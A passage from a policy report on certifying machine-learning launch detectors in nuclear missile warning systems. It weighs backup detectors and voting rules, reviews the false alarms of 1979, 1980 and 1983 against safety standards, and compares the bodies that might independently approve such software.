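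The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published considerations for using AI in nuclear power, covering data, explainability and work with human operators. When ONR wrote its report in April 2026, the IAEA was still preparing another document on safety and security.

There is no public sign that a nuclear power regulator has accepted a learned component in a category A function such as emergency shutdown. ONR knew of only a few AI deployments in plant operations, and especially few that supported safety-related functions. The closest precedent is probably from 2000, when the NRC accepted in principle, with conditions, that plants could use statistical models of normal sensor behaviour to decide when safety instruments need recalibration. Dennis cites this evaluation as a guide for modern machine learning. Such a model can affect safety, because it might leave a drifting sensor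 uncorrected, but it doesn't decide whether to shut the reactor down.

### A capped claim and a simpler detector

A warning authority could follow the same pattern. It would first decide how much reliability to credit to the learned detector, whatever its developers claimed. If the best evidence were 299 test launches without a miss, the authority might allow a claim of 1 miss in 100 for familiar launches and no claim for a mass attack. It would not raise these limits because the detector did better on old recordings.

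The authority would then put a simple detector beside the AI, such as the handwritten rule that opens a track after five bright scans. A separate team should write this program, and inspectors should be able to compare it with a table of requirements, as they did at Darlington. It should run on a separate computer, and its reports should bypass the network. For a mass attack, the safety case would depend on the simple detector and on radar.

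This would solve only part of the problem, because reactor designers have an advantage that designers of missile warning systems lack. A protection system can shut the reactor down in uncertain cases. Shutdown isn't perfectly safe, since the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. False shutdowns also have drawbacks. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI system that recommends less turbine maintenance, which causes more turbine failures and puts extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. But a plant can usually tolerate an occasional false shutdown.

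A missile warning system has no safe fallback equivalent to shutting down a reactor. Even reporting a "sensor fault" is not safe, because in a crisis leaders might suspect that an enemy had caused it.

### "Either" and "both" voting

At Sizewell B, either protection system can shut the reactor down. The rule makes a missed shutdown less likely at the price of more false ones, which is a good bargain for a reactor. Suppose a warning centre did the same with a learned detector that misses 1 launch in 100 and makes one false report every ten years, and a simple detector that misses 1 in 10 and makes one false report a year. If their errors were independent, the results would be:

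| Rule for a warning | Launches missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Learned detector alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 years |
| Simple detector alone | 1 in 10 | 10 in 10 years |
| Either is enough | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in 10 years |
| Both must agree | About 1 in 9 | Almost none |

If a report from either detector is enough, adding the backup cuts misses by a factor of ten but makes false reports 11 times as common. If both detectors must agree, false reports nearly disappear, but the pair misses more launches than the worse detector does alone. The estimate of almost no false reports is also optimistic. If the simple detector reacted to half of the sunlit clouds that fool the learned one, the pair would make a false report every 20 years.

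Designers could reduce the trade-off by setting the simple detector to report only very bright, unmistakable launches. If it then missed half of all launches but made only one false report in 50 years, the "either" rule would miss 1 launch in 200 and make a false report about every eight years. Compared with the learned detector alone, that is half as many misses and a fifth more false reports. This is probably a better use of a backup than running it at full sensitivity, though detecting dim launches would still depend on the learned detector.

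Voting among at least three independent detectors can reduce both missed launches and false alarms. If three such detectors each miss 1 percent of launches and wrongly report 1 percent of harmless scenes, requiring two of the three to agree cuts both rates to about 0.03 percent. Radar could be the third detector. But the learned detector and the simple one would use the same infrared data, so both could mistake the same harmless scene for a launch and outvote a radar that correctly detected nothing. A better rule would require one infrared detector and the radar to agree before the centre treats a launch as confirmed.

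That rule can't apply where there is no radar coverage. Elsewhere, it can't apply until the missile rises into the radar's view, and during those minutes the centre has only the two infrared detectors. It could alert crews when either one detects a launch and send commanders a provisional report only when both do, but commanders would then learn late of a launch that only one detected.

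## Past false warnings tested against the standards

Missile warning has its own incident record, which is short and partly secret but covers a few false alarms in enough detail to ask whether today's standards would have prevented them.

The main source for the US cases is a Senate inquiry by Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers at four command posts held a routine conference whenever the sensors picked up something odd. If there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The inquiry lists four of these, and the table adds the Soviet alarm of 1983:

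| Date | What set off the alarm | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile launch | Real object misread |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data reached live displays | Testing not kept apart from operations |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union fired four missiles in training, and one seemed to be heading for the United States | Real object misread |
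| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into messages | Hardware failure, with too few checks |
| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system reported five launches, probably because of sunlight on cloud | Real signal misread |

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD officers thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

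NORAD was testing new software on the computers that handled live warnings, and a simulated attack somehow got from the test into the regular displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, a story that *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, describes as a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that months of testing had not reproduced the failure. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

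Compliance would probably have prevented this alarm, because a competent assessor would not let developers run tests on a live safety computer. IEC 61508 fits this case better than DO-178C because it covers a system's operation and modification as well as its development. DO-178C's configuration management controls versions of software and data, but is less relevant to where an operator runs a test. Keeping testing physically separate from the live system also works even if nobody knows how the data leaked. After the alarm, NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

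NORAD had already seen the problem, however. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for an isolated test computer but did not get one because of a lack of funds. A standard would have helped only if someone could have withheld approval until the computer was funded, which is hard to do when a warning system must run continuously.

Separating simulated attacks from live displays would matter even more for a learned detector, because its developers would store many realistic simulations. The computers that hold them should have no route to a live display.

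### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In 1980 a chip in the communications equipment apparently began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes three alarms. In one, on 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. In another, on 3 June, it showed 2 missiles and then 200, and in under two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false count that day, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly already landed. The alarm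 lasted about half an hour.

NORAD then installed a software trap for the error and put its computers back into the same configuration, hoping to reproduce it. The error came back on 6 June, but the trap did not catch it at once, and the bomber crews started their engines again. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), attributes the error to a bad chip on a transmitter board. That diagnosis is likely but not certain, because the suspect chip did not fail again when tested.

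IEC 61508 suits this case well. Engineers who follow it assume that chips will fail and work out how the system would detect the failure. A common method is a checksum. The sender calculates a short number from the message before it enters the equipment that might corrupt it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. A 16-bit checksum misses about one in 65,536 random changes. NORAD added a check of this type after the alarms. It also removed the missile counts from its line-test messages and gave its staff their first display of what they were sending. A compliant design would very probably have included some of these measures from the start, so that when the chip failed, no one would have seen 200 missiles.

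DO-178C alone might not have prevented the false alarms. GAO attributed them partly to "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages". Yet a contractor who audited NORAD's software afterwards reported good traceability from requirements to test plans, which DO-178C requires. That traceability would not have helped if no requirement called for checking outgoing messages.

Staff could find it harder to recognise a false alarm from a learned detector. Hart and Goldwater give three clues that exposed the earlier alarms: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were getting different numbers. A learned detector that misread real infrared data could report a believable attack, and every command post would receive the same report. The checksum would miss the error because it only confirms that the message arrived intact. The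 only clue that might remain is a radar showing no missiles.

### September 1983: five launches and no broken part

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow. The computer reported a missile launch from a US base, and then four more. Less than five minutes after the first alarm, Petrov decided that the reports were false and said so.

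Petrov gave his reasons in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999). His superiors had often told him that a US attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. He knew the system had been rushed into service and was "raw". Soviet radars showed nothing, although this was weak evidence until missiles would have had time to rise into their view. He also said his decision was partly a guess. The launch reports had come so fast that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so others could also have stopped a mistake.

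The evidence for the Petrov case is much thinner than for the American ones. Most of the story comes from Petrov himself, and the official account was still secret when he gave the interview. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says that he "took no action", which isn't quite the same as telling others that the alarm was false.

The explanation that sunlight caused the alarm has better support, but it is still partly an inference. Forden and colleagues found that a line from the satellite, Cosmos 1382, through a missile base in Montana pointed at the sun when the alarm sounded. They call it a "guess" that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight into the sensor. The designers had made the satellites view the missile fields at a very shallow angle so that stray sunlight would cross more of the atmosphere and be absorbed. But high clouds lie above much of that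 air, and near the equinox they could act as mirrors. The shallow angle would then have made the sunlight reaching the sensor far stronger.

It is debatable whether the system had a fault. As far as outsiders know, no part had broken and the program ran as written. But Pavel Podvig, in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections properly, and programmers later rewrote the filter. He also says the designers wanted several satellites to watch the same area so that sunlight could not blind all of them at once. So they knew about reflections, but they apparently had not foreseen this alignment.

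### Harm without a fault

The car industry's standard for this kind of failure, ISO 21448, was published in 2022. It covers harm from a "functional insufficiency", a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology that exists even when every part works as designed. The insufficiency does no harm until a "triggering condition" exposes it. For example, a car's camera might work for years and then fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

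An engineer using IEC 61508 could call the 1983 alarm a systematic failure that began in the specification, so the two categories overlap. The remedies differ, though. IEC 61508 relies mainly on careful methods to keep mistakes out of the specification. ISO 21448 starts from the view that some conditions will escape any list, and developers have to go looking for them. It sorts conditions in four ways, which for a launch detector might look like this:

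| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Detector is right | Ordinary glare that it rejected in tests | A new rocket that it happens to recognise |
| Detector is wrong | A sun angle at which it has failed before | The 1983 alignment, before it happened |

Developers first analyse the sensors and software for likely triggering conditions and test those. They then run the system in varied, realistic conditions to find any they missed. They release it when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new triggering conditions afterwards.

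This process might have prevented the 1983 alarm. The positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile base are predictable, so an engineer who asked when they would line up could have calculated the dates. But the designers believed that the shallow angle protected the system, so they might never have asked. Trial operation would have been a slow way to discover the problem. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was launched in June 1982, according to Podvig's launch list, so it had been through only one earlier autumn equinox.

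The Soviet Union apparently fixed the problem in 1984 by adding a satellite in a different orbit. The missile fields were then always in view from two very different angles, so at least one view would be free of reflections at any moment, even during alignments that nobody had listed.

### Where a learned detector's errors would fall

Between January 1979 and June 1980, the four US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, or nearly seven a day. According to Hart and Goldwater, every one arose because a sensor had detected something real or staff had changed how the sensors were set up. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers and communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year. That makes sensor events roughly a thousand times as common as equipment errors. Most of these conferences were not serious mistakes, since the sensors were deliberately sensitive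 and people were there to sort out the results, but nearly all of the ambiguity came from outside the warning system.

GAO made a similar distinction. It considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but warned that false launch reports from sensors could happen again "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

A learned detector would do this work of interpreting sensor data. If its weights are frozen and its computer is working, its mistakes happen because training taught it the wrong response to some input. Most of its errors would therefore be functional insufficiencies. Chips would still fail and test data could still leak, but no more often than with handwritten software.

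Many training mistakes are ordinary faults. If a clerk labels 50 real launches as glare, that is a systematic fault, and an audit of the data could find it. But a network trained on perfectly labelled data will still get some unfamiliar scenes wrong.

DO-178C and most of IEC 61508's methods apply to the code and hardware around the network, so they mostly address the rarer kinds of failure. ISO 21448 and aviation's learning assurance directly address the more common kind. Neither was written for missile warning, and ISO 21448 would be much less effective there. A car maker can test cars in low sun thousands of times, but a warning authority sees far fewer launches and no attacks, so it has little chance to discover unknown conditions. ISO 21448 also excludes cyberattacks and was not written for an enemy who stages a false scene.

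### What the incident record leaves out

People know about these alarms because they were dramatic or because someone released the documents. The public didn't learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. At that time, the Air Force's full report on the November 1979 alarm was still awaiting a declassification decision. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), which concerns the radar error of October 1979, includes more records. Sources disagree on the date of even a famous call, in which an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. The Archive dated it to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) puts it in June 1980.

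The causes in the table may also reflect what officials preferred to blame. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that defence officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes when the deeper failings were in their organisations. The refusal to pay for a test computer supports his argument. Officials also disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, whereas GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

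In all three of the best-known cases, people rejected the warning in time. This is some evidence that human checks can work, but if people had believed a false alarm and acted on it, there might be nobody left to investigate it. Three successes are also weak evidence of how often crews would catch a more plausible error, especially given automation bias.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns missed detections, because a launch that no sensor detects usually leaves no record. Podvig concluded in 2002, from the satellites' orbits and the gaps in their coverage, that the Russian system could probably detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect single launches. No alarm had revealed that weakness. False alarms may even cause misses. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real alarm, but none of these incidents can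 show whether that would have happened.

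## Who could certify missile warning software

A certifier with the power to halt software testing might have got NORAD its isolated test computer before the false alarm of November 1979. A certifier for a learned detector would need that kind of power, as well as the knowledge to use it. Several US bodies already judge aircraft, reactors, nuclear weapons or warning systems:

| Body | Who chooses its head | Main source of money | Power to refuse | What it publishes |
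|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | President and Senate | Aviation taxes | Can refuse to certify an aircraft | Rules and special conditions |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | President and Senate | Fees from licence holders | Can refuse a reactor licence | Many applications and safety evaluations |
| Air Force Safety Center | Air Force | Defence budget | Can withhold safety certification from nuclear weapon software | Design rules, not results |
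| Nuclear Weapon System Safety Groups | The armed service responsible for the weapon | Defence budget | None | Procedures, not findings |
| Strategic Command, in its 2011 role | President and Senate | Defence budget | Could refuse to certify warning data | Very little |
| Pentagon's operational test office | President and Senate | Defence budget | Can reject a test plan but not a system | An annual report |
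| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | President and Senate | Its own budget from Congress | None | Most recommendations |
| GAO | President and Senate, after congressional leaders suggest names | Its own budget from Congress | None | Unclassified reports |

The president chooses most of these heads, so presidential appointment means little by itself. It matters more whether the certifier works for the organisation that wants the system in service. The FAA's administrator doesn't work for Boeing, but everyone in the four defence rows answers to the defence secretary, who is also responsible for fielding new warning systems.

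### How civil regulators can lose independence

The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' own employees to check compliance on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to do all the checks itself. These employees know the aircraft very well, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them. The Boeing 737 MAX's hazard rating turned out to be too low, and the House committee that investigated the aircraft cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, in which 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve these employees individually and by limiting what it could delegate on new safety-critical features.

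The FAA could legally have refused approval at any point, but it knew too little about the software to see a reason to. A warning authority could end up in the same position if only the contractor's engineers understood how the detector had been trained and tested.

Nuclear power regulators have struggled to stay independent. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to the new NRC. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter control of the AI industry, argues in *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* that executive orders in 2025 took away some of the NRC's independence. The orders let the White House budget office oversee the NRC's rule-making, required faster licensing, and told the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy Departments on radiation limits.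 The NRC can still refuse a licence. But President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, so an agency's founding law is clearly not enough to keep it independent.

### Independent judges within the weapons programme

Reviewers in the US nuclear weapons programme have some independence. The Air Force Safety Center is separate from the offices that buy and operate weapons, and its head reports to the Air Force's chief of staff. The NSCCA teams that search weapon software for sabotage can't belong to the developer's company. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) applies both DAFMAN 91-119 and the nuclear certification programme to missile software. No similar public instruction covers warning software, which appears to fall outside those rules.

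The Nuclear Weapon System Safety Groups review whole weapon systems. An armed service convenes a group for one study, chooses its chair and dissolves it after accepting its report. The most detailed public description is the Department of Defense's *Safety Studies and Reviews* (1996), though later editions may differ. Under the 1996 rules, members came from the armed services, Strategic Command, the Energy Department and a defence agency for nuclear weapons. None could be directly responsible for designing or producing the weapon under review. Members had to form their own judgements, and the chair had to record every minority opinion.

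If a majority of a group found hazardous conditions, the chair could recommend that operations stop immediately. The service then decided whether to accept the group's findings, and had to give reasons for any it rejected. A group could also draft rules that let a weapon stay in service with a known vulnerability. The Department of Defense wrote that the groups had "no oversight responsibility". A similar group set up by a warning authority to review a learned detector might well find its faults, but couldn't keep it out of service.

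As a second check on warheads, a law in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* requires the heads of the national security laboratories and the commander of Strategic Command to assess each year every warhead type they are responsible for. The law also provides for "dual validation teams", which give a laboratory a second opinion from experts at another one. This would transfer well to a learned detector. A laboratory with no stake in the contract could train its own network on the same archive, look for launches on which the two networks give different results, and report its findings separately.

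### Who certified warning data in 2011

In 2011, Strategic Command operated the warning satellites through one of its components, certified their data and relied on the resulting warnings. A user has a strong reason to reject bad data, because it will suffer from the mistakes. But it may want a new capability so much that it accepts weak evidence, and Strategic Command was also judging its own operation.

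The public learned little about these decisions. In one case, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an announcement by Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, that Strategic Command had certified a SBIRS sensor called HEO-2. The company said certification meant that the sensor had demonstrated "timely, accurate, and unambiguous warning data". That is nearly the same wording as the requirement, and the magazine's report included no error rate.

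The Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office at Strategic Command controlled changes to the system. It had to ensure that warning data met the rules but, as Hayes describes, it also had to advocate for new warning capabilities. If it had argued for a learned detector, it would also have had to judge whether the detector met the rules. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it.

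NORAD had its own controls. A U.S. Air Force instruction for missile warning and space surveillance units cites NORAD Instruction 10-3, whose title covers "Mission Integrity, Change Control Management and Test Control" for ITW/AA. Test control failed in November 1979, so NORAD seems to have turned that lesson into a standing rule, but the military applies that rule to itself.

Strategic Command has set numerical limits elsewhere. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems. Radio links between airborne command posts and missile silos counted as fully satisfactory if they worked 99 percent of the time, and as unacceptable below 96 percent. For some reliability measures, each armed service chose its own method of calculation and Strategic Command approved it. A service that couldn't run enough tests had to request a waiver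 and describe the risk. An authority could treat a detector's error rates in much the same way, although the system's user would again be the one evaluating it.

### How the roles have moved since 2011

The United States re-established Space Command in August 2019 and created the Space Force that December. Space Operations Command's *HQ Space Delta 4* (2022) describes how the two divided missile warning work as of late 2022. The Space Force trains and equips the crews who operate the satellites and radars. Space Command commands those crews and runs the missile warning centres, which pass processed warnings to national leaders along with NORAD's assessments.

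The directive doesn't name the office that now certifies the data. Strategic Command may have kept the job, because its commander has been responsible for NC3 as a whole since 2018. The job may also have moved to Space Command with the satellites. If Strategic Command kept it, certification is more independent than in 2011, because Strategic Command no longer operates the sensors. If Space Command took it over, one command still both operates the sensors and certifies their data. Either way, the certifier is inside the Defense Department.

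Space Operations Command also wrote that neither the satellites nor the radars can provide unambiguous strategic warning "by themselves". A certifier that approved only the infrared software would therefore cover only half of the evidence behind a warning. It would also need authority over the radar processing and any software that combines infrared and radar data, or nobody would be responsible for checking that the two stay separate.

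### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation comes closest to an independent judge within the Defense Department. Congress created the office in 1983 because it doubted that the armed services were testing their own weapons honestly. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, and must approve a major system's operational test plan before testing starts. Before full production, the director reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective. The office has covered SBIRS in its annual reports.

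However, the director can't stop the Pentagon from using a system that did badly. The office has also shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The office was overseeing well over 200 programmes, so each of the 46 people would have more than four. Evaluating a learned detector would require specialists in infrared sensing, statistics and machine learning, and the office can hardly assign all three to one programme.

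### Outside bodies that can investigate but not refuse

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is independent of the Defense Department, but it oversees the Energy Department's weapons plants and laboratories. Its founding law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves, and missile warning is even further outside its remit. The board can only make recommendations, but the energy secretary has to accept or reject them in writing, normally in public.

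The GAO has a wider reach, and its auditors have examined both NORAD's computers and the new missile warning satellites. They can check a programme against its own plans, get access to classified information and publish criticism that embarrasses the Pentagon. But they usually audit management, cost and schedule, and the Pentagon can reject their advice.

Congress is outside the military chain of command and can refuse to pay for a system or forbid its use until the Pentagon meets stated conditions. But legislators vote on programmes, usually once a year, and can't judge whether version 7 of a detector is worse than version 6.

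Independent bodies therefore do examine US nuclear systems. But apart from Congress, no publicly known body outside the Defense Department can refuse a missile warning system. A classified body with that authority could exist, though such a powerful regulator would be hard to keep out of budgets and public law for decades.

### Two fail-safe reviews in three decades

The United States has twice asked people outside its nuclear forces to review the whole system. In nuclear policy, a fail-safe review looks for ways to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. The first ended in 1992, with former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick in the chair. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes how her committee protected its independence. It took briefings from experts outside government, used red teams and considered dissenting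 views on the study groups' results. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear risks.)

There is strong evidence that the Navy made at least one important change on the committee's advice. It put coded locks on submarine missiles, finishing in 1996 or 1997. Most of the committee's other findings are still classified, and little is publicly known about what happened to its advice on nuclear command and control.

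Congress ordered the second review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, it was to cover the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and ITW/AA. Its aims included preventing the use of a nuclear weapon because of a false warning. This scope is broader than that of the nuclear surety rules and would include a president ordering a launch on false information. Congress justified the review by citing new cyber, space and information warfare threats. It is not publicly known whether the reviewers looked at machine learning.

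Sources disagree about whether Congress was briefed on the review. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review finished in 2024 and that Congress was briefed on it. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief from the European Leadership Network, assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed. NTI is probably right, because it helped get the review into law and states the briefing as a fact. Berghofer also found no public statement from the Trump administration about the findings or plans to act on them.

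Berghofer calls the reviewers in both cases "semi-independent", which seems fair. They had access to secrets without being part of the nuclear forces, but the defence secretary chartered both reviews and his department decided what to do with the results. Reviews thirty years apart also can't replace certification, because a contractor that retrained a detector once a year would produce about 30 versions between reviews.

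### What other nuclear-armed states have disclosed

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States is known to have carried out such reviews. France sets out its equivalent for safeguards, called government control of nuclear deterrence, in its published defence code. One chain of authority carries out nuclear orders and another handles security, with a special gendarmerie unit. The government reports to parliament on the arrangement and last updated it substantially in 2024. Berghofer considers this a good example of openness that doesn't give away secrets, but she mentions no process for approving warning software.

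A British Defence Ministry group appears to audit the vulnerability of the nuclear deterrent, but little about its work is public. Berghofer found only one recent exchange in Parliament on the subject, in 2023, when a member of the House of Lords asked whether Britain would hold a review like the American one.

Britain and Canada also have a direct interest in US certification, because both receive information from ITW/AA. Canada helps run NORAD, so it has some influence over the assessment. It isn't publicly known whether either country could object to a learned detector in the US system.

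Much less is known about the other countries. NTI has held workshops on fail-safe reviews with experts and officials from China, India, Pakistan, Britain and France, but that doesn't show that any of these governments has an independent body to judge such software. The term "fail-safe" also doesn't translate easily into Chinese or Russian, which complicates discussion. If Russia or China put a learned detector into its warning system, other countries would probably have no way to find out who had approved it or on what evidence.

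### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of NTI called for all nuclear-armed states to hold a new kind of review that takes AI into account. Her article, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, lists assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that people remain central to decisions and that engineers can test new technology adequately.

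All three assumptions are doubtful for a learned detector. Williams also points out that AI could influence a nuclear decision through intelligence analysis or cyber operations without being part of the command system. A reviewer of the whole system could catch this influence, which a certifier examining one detector would miss. But a review produces only advice, so under her proposal someone else would still have to decide whether each new version may enter service.

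Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make a broader criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that societies spent decades settling how much risk to accept from nuclear and other safety-critical systems, and that engineers still have to meet those limits. In their view, AI companies and some AI safety groups have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own and used talk of an arms race to justify faster military adoption. Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet the same thresholds as other defence systems.

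They are mainly concerned with large general-purpose models, not small networks that score infrared tracks. Even so, the Defense Innovation Unit's request for threat-detection software is a good example of their concern, because the unit asked only for improvement over existing systems. A safety threshold would instead set a maximum error rate, regardless of how well the old system performed.

The argument is harder to apply to strategic warning because there may be no established limit on the error rate to defend. Strategic Command has not published one, so someone would have to set the first. Khlaaf and West would want democratic debate over that choice, but the number might have to stay secret.

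AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which Khlaaf co-wrote, extends the criticism to regulators. It describes efforts to weaken long-established nuclear safety practices so that companies can build civil and military facilities faster, and to use generative AI to speed up licensing. If those efforts continue, a warning authority that copied the NRC's methods would need to make sure it was not copying a weakened version.

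The Arms Control Association favours security agreements between states on operational safeguards for human control. These could help where national reviews don't, because one country's false alarm endangers others. However, compliance would be very hard to verify for software, and no agreement would work without someone in each country who could check the system.

### Arguments against an outside regulator

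Secrecy is one difficulty. An adversary who read in a public report that a detector misses a certain missile under thick cloud would know what to build and when to launch it. Even details that are harmless separately can be sensitive in combination. Hayes reports that when Strategic Command released its weapon testing instruction, it withheld some unclassified passages because together they could reveal classified relationships.

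But a certifier can be independent without publishing everything. Kirkpatrick's committee worked with classified material, and Britain's civil nuclear regulator licenses the sites where the country makes its warheads, although it doesn't control the weapons' design. A security-cleared panel could keep its test results secret and publish only how many versions it examined, how many it objected to and whether the defence secretary overruled it.

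A better objection is that certification could take too long. If an adversary fields a new missile and a contractor retrains the detector to recognise it, a year-long review would leave crews with the older version in the meantime. The Pentagon has dealt with a similar problem for weapons. Its 1996 manual allowed the defence secretary to approve safety rules temporarily when there was no time for the full process. The Energy Department had seven days to respond, and the approval lasted six months at most. A panel could approve a retrained detector temporarily in the same way, provided that the new version passed a fixed set of earlier tests and the old one kept running beside it.

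Qualified certifiers would also be hard to find. Williams writes that the builders of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. General John Hyten, who led Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that the existing system was highly reliable but that he couldn't effectively explain why. An outside panel would probably recruit from the laboratories, contractors and commands it was supposed to judge.

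The shortage of experts is a good reason to start with a small panel for a few critical systems rather than a large new agency. The panel could borrow specialists from the weapons laboratories, the FAA and the NRC, and could adopt the three-year hiring ban that protects NSCCA teams. The shortage is a weak argument for leaving the decision inside the military, because the military has to recruit from the same small group.

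Finally, a commander who must answer for a missed attack may reasonably object to a regulator choosing the equipment. If the panel refused a better detector and the old one then missed a launch, the panel would share the blame, but the commander would still have to deal with the consequences. Aviation handles this by having the FAA decide whether an aircraft type may fly and making the captain responsible for each flight.

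The separation works less well for missile warning because warnings can't stop while a dispute is settled. Refusing a new detector is fairly safe as long as the existing software still works. But if the old software can't process data from new satellites, a refusal could leave part of the world unwatched, and an absolute veto would be hard to defend.

A panel could instead have the power to block a version unless the defence secretary overruled it in writing and sent the reasons to the congressional armed services committees within a few days. Similarly, the energy secretary already has to answer the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in writing. Congress could appoint some of the members for fixed terms and fund the panel separately, so that the Pentagon couldn't cut its staff after an unwelcome finding. The secretary could still overrule every objection, but would have to sign each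 decision, and Congress would know about it before the next budget.
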